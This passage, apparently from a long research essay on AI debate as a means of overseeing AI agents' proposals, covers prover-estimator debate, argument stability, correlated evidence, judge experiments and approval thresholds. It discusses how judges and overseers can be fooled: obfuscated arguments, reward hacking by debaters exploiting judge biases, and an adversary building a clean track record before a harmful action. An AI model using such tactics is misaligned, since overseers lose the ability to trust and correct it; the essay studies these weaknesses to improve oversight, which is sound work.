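In the second row, the estimator first gives the claim 16 percent. It then admits that all five studies are good, which implies 100 percent for the claim, so the prover wins 10 × (1 − 0.16) points for having said "too low". In the third row, the estimator stays consistent by giving each study 30 percent, since five independent studies at 30 percent each have about a 16 percent chance of being mostly good. The judge then looks at one study and finds it sound, so the prover wins 100 × (1 − 0.30) points. Lying saves the estimator less than one point at the start and loses it far more later.

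A prover might defend a false claim with an obfuscated argument, like the one about the large number. Suppose the argument has 300 steps, all needed for the conclusion, and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. In ordinary debate the critic would have to find the false step. Here the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 percent and each step a 1 in 300 chance of being false. The first reward is zero, and the estimator's probabilities are consistent.

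The prover can still pick a step and say that the estimator rated it too low. It will be right 299 times in 300 and win a third of a point each time. Once in 300 times, the judge will find the step false and the prover will lose 99.7 points, so its average gain is zero. The prover would have to know where the flaw is to do better, so under this protocol not knowing is a disadvantage.

### What the protocol guarantees

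*Soundness* here means that a prover does not gain by lying. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator, needing not much more computation than the prover, that limits the prover's average payoff. The limit is roughly what an honest prover could secure, multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover who answers half of the questions wrongly can therefore expect at most about half as much as an honest one.

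*Completeness* means that an honest prover can secure that payoff on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. This requires that the prover know the right answer to every subclaim and that the argument be *stable*, a condition on how subclaims support the main claim. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, a prover who has settled on its best strategy will answer nearly all of them correctly, provided the estimator responds well to that strategy.

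Both guarantees concern what debaters will learn over many questions, and do not ensure that the overseer gets the right verdict in each debate. An overseer can use the prover's average payoff to see whether training has worked, but there is no such average when judging a single important proposal.

The proof of soundness shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting any error the prover could exploit, and making these corrections requires knowing the right answers. The resulting estimator is fairly small if each claim has few subclaims, but the bound on its size at least quadruples with each extra subclaim. Training would have to find such an estimator by other means, and *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that trained agents fell into degenerate strategies instead.

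The estimator also has to know roughly what the prover knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) introduced the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, where a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is much stronger, the estimator might rate the false step as highly as the others, and the prover could steer the debate away from it.

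### Stability

The honest prover needs stability because an estimator can spread a large lie over many small ones. Even if every step of the 300-step argument is true, and so is the conclusion, a lying estimator can give the same figures as before, 0 percent for the main claim and a 1 in 300 chance of being false for each step. The first payment then falls from 1 point to zero. The figures are consistent, so the prover wins nothing in the comparison. When the judge finds the chosen step true, the prover wins only a third of a point, so the lie saves the estimator two thirds of a point.

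The estimator gives the same answers whether the long argument is honest or obfuscated. The honest prover still scores a third of a point while the dishonest one scores zero, but with 3,000 steps the difference would be a thirtieth of a point.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras originally defined stability with two numbers, ε and ρ. Let *p*ᵢ be the right probability of subclaim *i*, and *q*ᵢ the estimator's, each given any answers to the earlier subclaims. The argument is stable if

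|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| < ε for every subclaim implies |P(main claim under *p*) − P(main claim under *q*)| < ρε, with 0 < ρ < 1.

Small errors about the subclaims must therefore produce an even smaller error about the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator who gives each subclaim a 90 percent probability should give the main claim, say, 95 percent. An argument that relies on a majority of five studies can meet this requirement. If all five are good and the estimator gives each 98 percent, the majority is wrong only 0.008 percent of the time. An argument that needs all five studies doesn't meet it, because five 2 percent errors can make the conclusion wrong 9.6 percent of the time.

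The definition limits the estimator's error about each subclaim even after it has been wrong about the earlier ones, so the errors can hardly all happen together. A revised version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem and drops this restriction. It calls an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε about each subclaim make the main claim come out wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors combine. Here ρ can be greater than 1:

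| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| All 30 premises must be true | 30 |
| Most of five studies must be good, and all five are | 5/3 |
| Most papers in a large literature must support the claim, and two thirds do | 4 |
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and 50 do | 50 |

The first row is Adams's bound again, since 30 error probabilities of ε can add up to 30ε. In the second row, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five studies are. The expected number of wrong studies is 5ε, so the probability that at least three are wrong is at most 5ε/3.

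The new definition allows arguments that need every premise, but the stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ per round to deter a lying estimator. In the debate with 300 steps, they would have to be 1, 300 and 90,000 points. The estimator would then lose 300 points by lying, but the honest prover's guaranteed point would be a tiny fraction of the final stake. If training is noisy, the debaters may never learn from a difference that small.

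Li and colleagues show that ρ also measures how hard a flawed argument is to catch by sampling. Without estimating any probabilities, the second debater in their protocol either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so a paper picked at random from the 66 exposes the prover about a quarter of the time. If the prover says only 50 of 99, one misreported paper could make the claim of a majority false, and a random pick from the 50 might find it only once in 50 tries.

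If the subclaims have subclaims of their own, the chances of catching a false claim at each level multiply. With ρ = 4 at each of two levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/16. If a claim needs all of 30 premises, and each of those needs 30 more, the guaranteed minimum is only 1/900. The second debater needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues guarantee correctness on each individual question, with high probability after enough repetitions, and the honest strategies work whatever the opponent does.

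Li and colleagues think that people should distrust any argument that depends on uncertain human judgement at every step and would fail if any one judgement were wrong. This is sensible advice about how confident to be in the conclusion. But the conclusion could still be true, and some true conclusions may have no stronger argument to support them.

### Five pieces of evidence

The 2025 version of the paper also included a theorem on making an unstable argument stable by supporting every uncertain claim with several independent pieces of evidence and going by the majority. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1950s how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating them. The revised version omits the theorem, but the arithmetic behind it is still useful to an overseer.

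If five independent pieces of evidence are each right 90 percent of the time, most of them will be right 99.1 percent of the time. With eleven pieces, the figure is 99.97 percent. An argument that needs all five to be right succeeds only 59 percent of the time. Everything depends on how the errors are related, though. In each row below, every piece of evidence is right 90 percent of the time:

| How the errors are related | Most are right | All five are right |
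|---|---|---|
| Only one piece can be wrong at a time | 100% | 50% |
| The errors are independent | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| A shared fault makes all five wrong 5% of the time, and the other errors are independent | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| All the errors come from one shared source | 90% | 90% |
| Exactly three pieces are wrong whenever any is | 83.3% | 83.3% |

A shared source of error makes the majority less reliable but makes it more likely that all five are right. If the agent's 30 premises could fail only together, all 30 would be more likely to be true than if they failed independently. But the last four of five studies supporting one premise would add no evidence if the studies could fail only together.

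Statisticians measure this loss with an *effective number* of items. Suppose *n* measurements each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

The average of *m* independent measurements has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Survey researchers call the expression in brackets the *design effect*. It arises when they interview several people from one household, who often give similar answers. If *r* is 0.1, fifty measurements are worth 8.5 independent ones. However many measurements there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is 10 in this case and 100 even for a correlation of only 0.01. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, applies the same formula to debate and notes that a judge examining the items one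 by one would not detect a correlation this small.

The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to majorities. Two sets of evidence can have nearly the same correlation between their errors and still fail in different ways. In the table, for example, the correlation is about 0.47 in the third row and 0.44 in the last, but the majority is much less reliable in the last.

### Why the judge cannot check independence

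Each of the five pieces of evidence is 90 percent reliable in every row of the table, so a judge who examines them one by one can't tell which row applies. Asking for more evidence doesn't help either, because new items may share the same fault.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that questions to the human oracle cannot establish that pieces of evidence are independent, and that somebody needs other knowledge, such as what caused each piece. For example, a table of results may not show whether two studies used the same faulty instrument. The debaters could argue about this as a further claim, but the evidence for that claim would have to be independent too. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

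When an argument relies on a majority of the evidence, a mistake about independence can make the protocol less safe as well as less useful, even though the soundness guarantee holds without stability. Taking the majority changes the question from "Is this premise true?" to "Does most of the evidence support it?" The protocol can reward a correct answer to the second question even when everyone involved is wrong about the first.

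The low lead readings from Washington's taps shared an error of this kind because every sample came from strongly chlorinated water. A judge could have checked every laboratory report, found each one accurate, and still missed the error.

Opinions from AI systems can share errors as well. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes rules for recording how AI agents reach decisions, treats agreement among language models as weak evidence unless the models bring in new evidence that someone has checked. Its reason is that even models from different companies learned from overlapping data. The advice seems right for facts missing from that data. But models may still make independent arithmetic mistakes, and comparing their answers would catch those.

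Past cases can reveal how often errors coincide. If an overseer knows the error rate *e* of a large number of interchangeable items and the correlation *r* between their errors, a standard inequality due to Cantelli limits how often the majority is wrong:

P(majority wrong) ≤ *v*/[*v* + (½ − *e*)²], where *v* = *re*(1 − *e*).

With an error rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 5.3 percent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* proposes using this bound to decide when to trust a majority, but notes that a patient adversary could build a clean record first. The same problem can arise with an honest agent, because sources that err independently about routine actions may all be wrong about an unusual one.

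### Barnes and Irving on stable arguments

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, Elizabeth Barnes, who with Christiano had described the problem of obfuscated arguments, commented that the technical work was impressive but the paper's title was somewhat misleading. She did not think the result should change anyone's view of the problem much. She read the 2025 definition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including *conjunctive* arguments, which need every premise to be true, and proofs that need every step.

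Barnes also thought that the protocol left her original examples unsolved, including the honest physics arguments with 20 or 30 nodes. She had always seen completeness as the difficulty. An overseer can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would also ignore the honest ones that look the same.

Irving agreed. The post already included the caveats that the paper did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and that finding independent evidence was an open empirical question. In his reply, he added that researchers needed more experiments with people and more datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because later studies had been too small in various ways to detect the problem. The two therefore disagree mainly about how reassuring the theorem should be.

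Barnes saw two ways debate might still work despite obfuscated arguments. First, such arguments might rarely arise, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater usually has a compact and stable argument to give instead. She conceded that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might find a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw, as they would with the primality test but not with the search for factors.

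Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, suggested a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue over whether the proof uses a second theorem. The judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

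The later definition makes Barnes's objection a matter of degree. A conjunctive argument with five premises has ρ = 5, which is close to the 4 for a two-thirds majority and seems manageable. One with 300 premises has ρ = 300. Her physics arguments lie in between, and if they were split over several levels, the work they require would multiply. The later definition also makes it easier to calculate how much work a conjunctive argument requires, but the argument is as fragile as before.

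### A case with uneven support

The case for chloramine combined both kinds of argument. It was conjunctive overall, because all five premises had to be true, but some premises had several lines of evidence. For example, chemists could explain why chloramine forms fewer by-products, and utilities elsewhere could confirm it with measurements. The main evidence for the premise that nothing else would change was Fairfax County's experience.

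Suppose that each of the first four premises has five independent pieces of evidence, that the fifth premise has only one, and that each piece has a 90 percent chance of being right. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a premise is true when most of its evidence is right. Each of the first four premises then has a 99.1 percent chance of being true, and the fifth has a 90 percent chance. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 87 percent.

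Even unlimited evidence for the first four premises could not raise the probability of the whole case above 90 percent. Two more independent pieces of evidence for the fifth premise would raise it to 94 percent, because two of the three pieces would then have to be wrong for that premise to fail. If instead the five pieces of evidence for each of the first four premises shared one source of error, every premise would be only 90 percent probable, and the probability of the whole case would fall to 59 percent.

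A critic can also use the measure of stability to decide which evidence to check. The whole case has ρ = 4 × 5/3 + 1, or about 7.7. A critic who can examine only one of the 21 pieces should choose at random, but be three times as likely to pick the lone piece for the fifth premise as any other piece, because a single error there is enough to defeat the case. The critic then has about a 13 percent chance of finding an error whenever errors in the evidence have made the conclusion wrong.

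An overseer who strictly applied Barnes's reading of the 2025 definition would reject this case even if every premise were true, because one mistake can overturn it. Rejecting every proposal with a thinly supported premise would block many good actions, and would have left Washington's by-products near the limit. The overseer may be able to ask for more support instead, but that depends on the empirical question that Brown-Cohen and Irving left open, and the answer probably differs from premise to premise. Measurements are easy to repeat with different people and instruments. Premises about the effects of an untried action will tend to have the fewest lines of evidence.

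More evidence for the fifth premise would have been easy to collect in 2000 but might have been worth little. The overseer could have added the low lead readings from Washington's taps and a water engineer's opinion to Fairfax County's record. All three would have supported the switch, but none took account of the earlier strong chlorine. A trial on pipes dug up from the city would have been a better addition because it would have taken account of that chlorine.

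## Experiments with judges who cannot check every claim

An overseer who cannot dig up the pipes has to judge by what the debaters write about them. Researchers have tested how well people and AI models judge in that position, but nearly always on questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. How much we can learn from an experiment about justifications for real-world actions depends largely on which claims its judges could check themselves.

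### Quotations from a hidden story

In the first studies, two debaters who had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the earliest of these experiments, in 2022. In 2023 Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. They found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

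In a 2024 study of AI debaters by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 76 percent after a consultancy with an AI adviser, and 60 percent with no help. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, however, the consultancy comparison was rather easy to beat because the AI judge believed the adviser about 90 percent of the time. A later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training models to win debates raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training them as consultants did not produce a similar gain.

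The debaters in these studies could quote the story, and a program checked whether the quoted words were in it. This gave the judge a few facts that neither side could invent. A quotation can still mislead, but the opponent can answer by quoting the sentence that follows it. Because the question is about the story, any fact that would overturn an argument is also in the story, which both debaters have read.

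A judge has no such text to check an agent's forecast against. The judge could use a quotation to confirm that Fairfax County had used chloramine, but not to confirm what the lead readings in Washington would be a year later.

Judging remained difficult even with verified quotations. Khan and colleagues traced two thirds of the wrong verdicts to poor choices of quotations by honest debaters. Their AI judges also often believed quotations that the program had not confirmed, despite warnings.

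In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On the other tasks, the advantage was small or absent.

### Yes-or-no questions about invented worlds

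In a 2026 experiment, a judge who could check a few claims did worse than one who could check none. A researcher had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, wars and trade, and 106 questions that required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and debated each question three times, one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask a checker whether the description supported a particular claim. The checker answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

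The wrong side won this often:

| Claims the judge could check | Large judge (70B) | Small judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Most rows cover 318 debates, in which the large judge gave 6 wrong verdicts with no checks and 28 with one check. The last row shows no errors but covers only 39 debates, and a judge with an error rate as high as 7 percent could make no errors in so few. The row is therefore weak evidence that many checks solve the problem.

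Most of the large judge's new mistakes came from wrong answers by the checker. In one debate, the judge used the checker to find out whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The description included the payment but no mention of a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed", but the checker returned "no". This made the honest debater appear to be lying. A better checker would prevent some of these mistakes.

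Most of the small judge's mistakes were of another kind. It chose to check a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, was told the claim was true, and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument. A better checker would not prevent this, and an overseer judging an agent's case for an action has many chances to make the same mistake. The readings of by-products in Washington's water were accurate, and an overseer who confirmed them might have felt more confident that nothing else would change, though the readings had no bearing on that.

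The experiment was small and used one family of models. The large judge was also right 98 percent of the time without checking anything, which suggests that the wrong answers were easy to recognise from the arguments alone.

### People who research an AI system's answer

Human judges with internet access can settle more than judges who only read debates, but they have to find the evidence themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. It was right on three quarters of the questions.

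In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. They moved less towards the model's answer in general, so they also benefited less when it was right.

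The second experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, a shorter version of *Confirmation Bias*). For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The group with suggestions was right on 73 percent of the questions, and the group without them on 74 percent. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75 percent.

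For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39 percent of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing can justify some increase in confidence. Suppose an answer has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and a search would expose a wrong answer 30 percent of the time. People who find nothing should then raise their confidence in the answer from 75 to 81 percent. But people who find a contradiction should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 57 percent, whereas in the experiment it rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An overseer who looks for side effects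 of a proposal and finds none can make the same mistake.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in successful conversations and 5.6 in unsuccessful ones. They may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model does not. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with an advanced model arguing for its own preferred answer.

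### Judges of code, logic and mathematics

A judge of a computer program or a mathematical solution needs no new facts from the world and is limited only by skill and time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on such tasks. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model decided whether to agree, and the two exchanged arguments. A weaker model of the same family judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges saw only the proposer's defense.

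After a reader questioned their original measure, Elasky and colleagues reported the gains in accuracy from debate:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 10.8 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.6 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 2.5 |
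| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.6 (not significant) |

Even some of the clear gains from debate depend on what it is compared with. With the gpt-oss models on mathematics, the judge did as well when it saw the solution without any defence of it as it did after a debate. The gain was over a judge that had become too trusting after hearing the proposer defend the solution repeatedly.

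The debates helped mainly because the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge in the stronger Qwen pair was correct in about 88 percent of cases when the critic was right, but in only 47 percent when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges often just approved what the critic wrote. The weakest judges summarised the arguments without checking them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did try.

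So a judge may gain from debate without examining the argument at all, but only if the critic knows more than the judge does.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what later rounds add. Elasky and colleagues found that the whole benefit came from the solution and the first critique. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found that a rebuttal increased accuracy further. That project also generated many versions of each speech and kept the ones most likely to win, as a lower-compute substitute for training. The resulting gains in accuracy were small and not statistically significant.

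### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. A model rewarded by a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*. Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In a second, another copy of the trained model criticised the solution and won whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. A third version rewarded correct answers directly. In the first two, the experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results.

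| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also saw a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. Later in training, accuracy without a critic fell from its peak even as the judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. This second result is more useful because, on tasks where nobody has the answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

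In early runs with no word limit, however, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts, so Kenton and colleagues capped its critiques at 150 words. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critics still relied partly on forceful presentation. They accept critics that argue against correct solutions, because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. But they admit that a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. In the physics debates of Barnes and Christiano, an honest argument could have more than 30 parts, and 150 words would cover few of them.

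Without such limits, Kenton and colleagues expect models to learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved while critics misled the judge with unfounded objections. A July 2026 update to that work reports that a weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, as did a stronger judge, though more slowly. The update's main results come from one training run per method on competition mathematics.

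Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts 40 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of incorrect ones. A solver is four times as likely to be accepted when it is right, so training still pushes it towards correct answers. An overseer deciding on a single proposal, however, relies on the verdict itself, and this judge would reject 60 percent of good proposals. Success in training is therefore limited evidence that debate can decide whether an agent should act.

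Guan and Hou trained models for the prover-estimator debate, in which the critic, called the estimator, states probabilities and does not have to locate a false step. The debaters were small Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They debated questions about long stories, and two commercial AI models ruled on the final subclaim. Although the estimator also had the story, its accuracy stayed around 60 percent and did not clearly improve with training. Training barely changed the prover, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

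Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, not merely a lack of scale. Their evidence does not clearly separate these explanations. The models were small, the argument trees were shallow, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou planned to compare the method with ordinary debate and with direct answers, but they give no results for either. They also did not measure obfuscation, the problem the method is meant to solve. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train with weak debaters, but not how strong ones would behave.

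### Questions without a known answer

All of these experiments used questions that somebody could mark:

| Experiment | What the judge could settle | What fixed the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, 2023–2024 | Whether a quotation was in the story | The story |
| Invented worlds | A few claims, through a checker that made mistakes | The written description |
| Recchia and colleagues | Whatever 20 minutes of research turned up | Experts |
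| Elasky and colleagues | Any step within the judge's ability | Tests and answer keys |
| Kenton and colleagues | Any step within the judge's ability | An answer key |
| Guan and Hou | The last subclaim, by asking another AI model | The story |

Few published experiments cover contested factual claims, forecasts or plans where nobody had access to the truth during the debate, because researchers need the right answers to measure how often judges are right. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that its tasks were chosen so that a program could verify the solutions, and names research proposals and experimental plans as the harder case that motivated the work.

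When there is no known right answer, researchers tend to measure persuasion. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts on set motions, and five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters' opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether that side was a person or the model. The result shows that AI arguments can compete with those of experienced debaters, but it does not show whether the raters ended up closer to the truth.

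Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge's verdicts in place of correct answers on tasks without an answer key. That seems workable for a summary of a long document, since the stronger judge can read it more carefully. For a forecast, the stronger judge has no access to the outcome either, and may share the debaters' mistakes.

Forecasts allow a better test. Researchers could hold debates about open questions, record the judges' probabilities, and score those probabilities after the questions resolve, much as ForecastBench scores AI forecasters. Like other forecasting records, the results would cover only questions that resolve soon and plans that somebody carries out.

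Some researchers doubt that this gap matters that much. Jacob Pfau thinks experience with current models gives good reason to expect that skills learned on checkable tasks will transfer well enough to be useful on questions that are harder to check, and that debate could make the transfer more reliable. A model that has learned to state its reasoning honestly in mathematics may well do the same when it proposes an experiment. But an honest debater can still lack relevant facts, and the experiments so far do not measure how well the skills transfer.

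### Designs that could detect obfuscation

Even for questions with known answers, the experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes agreed with Irving that later studies had been too weak to detect the problem. She wants experiments with well-informed, well-trained and deeply engaged human judges, and would count them as successful only if the judges reach the correct answer very reliably.

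Most studies instead test whether debate does significantly better than some baseline. Barnes objects that this requires many debates, so each one has to be short and shallow. For example, a study needs about 1,250 judgements per group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 75 percent. If it succeeds, the judges are still wrong a quarter of the time, and the researchers may not know why. But 59 independent debates with no wrong verdicts would show, at the usual confidence level, that judges are right more than 95 percent of the time. With so few debates, each one can be long. If the dishonest side wins once, the researchers can go through the transcript to find out how.

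Most experiments published since that exchange do not meet this standard. The judges are usually small AI models, and many of the debates consist of a solution and a short critique. An obfuscated argument requires room for many steps and a skilled debater who is trying to build one. Finding no obfuscation under these conditions is weak evidence that stronger debaters could not produce it.

Some earlier plans came closer to what Barnes recommends. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described a design in which the judge trains extensively on questions with known answers, and a debate may end undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing argument. Under this design, some questions take enormous resources to resolve and others perhaps cannot be resolved. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a similar rule. Debaters can support their claims with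 scientific papers or with code that the judge runs, and a judge who thinks that one side argued much better may still leave the probability at 50 percent. The judge therefore does not have to believe the better of two inadequate arguments, but most debates about forecasts or claims that nothing is missing may end without a verdict.

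## Deciding on an action whose case cannot be settled

When a debate ends without a verdict, the overseer still has to accept or reject the proposal. Mathematicians can leave a conjecture open for a century, but an overseer who postpones a decision has refused the action for now. The overseer therefore has to judge whether the support is strong enough to act on, rather than whether the argument is correct. That depends on how much good or harm the action could do and how likely it is to work.

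### How sure the overseer has to be

Suppose an action works with probability *p*. It brings a gain *G* if it works and a loss *L* if it fails, both compared with refusing. On average, acting is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

and refusing is worth 0. Acting is better if *pG* > *L* − *pL*. Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, so the overseer should act only if

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

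For a gain of 10, the required probability depends on the loss as follows:

| Loss if the action fails | Required probability of success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% |

The overseer often doesn't need to know the exact probability of success. If one adviser puts it at 75 percent and another at 95 percent, both should approve the action when the loss is 20 and refuse it when the loss is 1,000. Their disagreement matters when the loss is 100. In the last row, even a long track record would hardly help, because it would take about 300,000 harmless actions to show that failures are rare enough.

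The loss is also a forecast, and a typical failure may be a poor guide to it. Suppose nine failures in ten cause a loss of 100 and the tenth causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then 1,090, and the required probability of success rises from 90.9 to 99.1 percent. An agent that describes only the usual failure makes its proposal look much safer than it is.

### Actions that can be undone

The same case can justify a reversible action but not an irreversible one. Suppose an action has a 90 percent chance of success and a gain of 10, and a failure does 5 units of harm a month. If the harm continues for 20 months, the loss is 100 and acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If an overseer notices the harm and stops it after four months, the loss is 20 and acting is worth 7. The argument that the action will succeed is equally strong in both situations, but acting is worthwhile in the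 second because a failure does less harm.

An action is reversible in practice only if people detect the harm, work out what to undo, and are able to undo it. Washington's switch to chloramine could be reversed for short periods, but apparently not permanently. According to DC Water's *Annual Switch to Chlorine Suspended This Spring* (2005), the aqueduct had gone back to chlorine for a few weeks every year since spring 2002. But in April 2004 Jacobus, the head of the aqueduct, told The Washington Times (2004) that it could not go back to free chlorine and still comply with EPA's rules.

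Detection was also slow. According to a letter from EPA (2004) to the aqueduct and the utility, EPA received the utility's report of 75 parts per billion of lead on 26 August 2002, nearly 22 months after the switch. EPA hired a corrosion expert in May 2003, and a corrosion inhibitor did not reach the whole city until August 2004. Changing the treatment could not undo people's earlier exposure to lead.

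An overseer should therefore estimate how long it would really take to reverse the action, and count the harm done in the meantime as part of the loss. It helps to decide before the action starts who will measure the harm and what measurement will be grounds for stopping the action.

### The value of a pilot

A *pilot* is a small trial of an action before full use. Take again a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a 90 percent chance of success. Suppose a pilot costs 1, does no other harm, and never stops an action that would have worked. If it misses a share *m* of the failures, its value is

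0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *m* × 100 − 1 = 8 − 10*m*.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Run a pilot that always reveals failure | 8 |
| Run a pilot that misses half of the failures | 3 |
| Run a pilot that misses 80% of the failures | 0 |

Even the pilot that misses half of the failures makes it worth pursuing a proposal the overseer should otherwise refuse. If the action passes, its chance of success rises from 90 to 94.7 percent, above the required 90.9. False alarms also reduce the benefit, but by less than missed failures do. A pilot that wrongly stops a tenth of the good actions loses 0.9 on average.

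Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, test first or do nothing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses two thresholds and recommends a test only when the probability of disease lies between them. In the example, a pilot that misses half of the failures is the best choice when the chance of success is between 85 and 98 percent. Below 85 percent, the overseer should refuse without a pilot, and above 98 percent, the pilot isn't worth running. With a pilot that always reveals failure, the range widens to 10 to 99 percent, so a good enough test can make it reasonable to pursue a proposal that will probably fail.

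### Failures that a pilot misses

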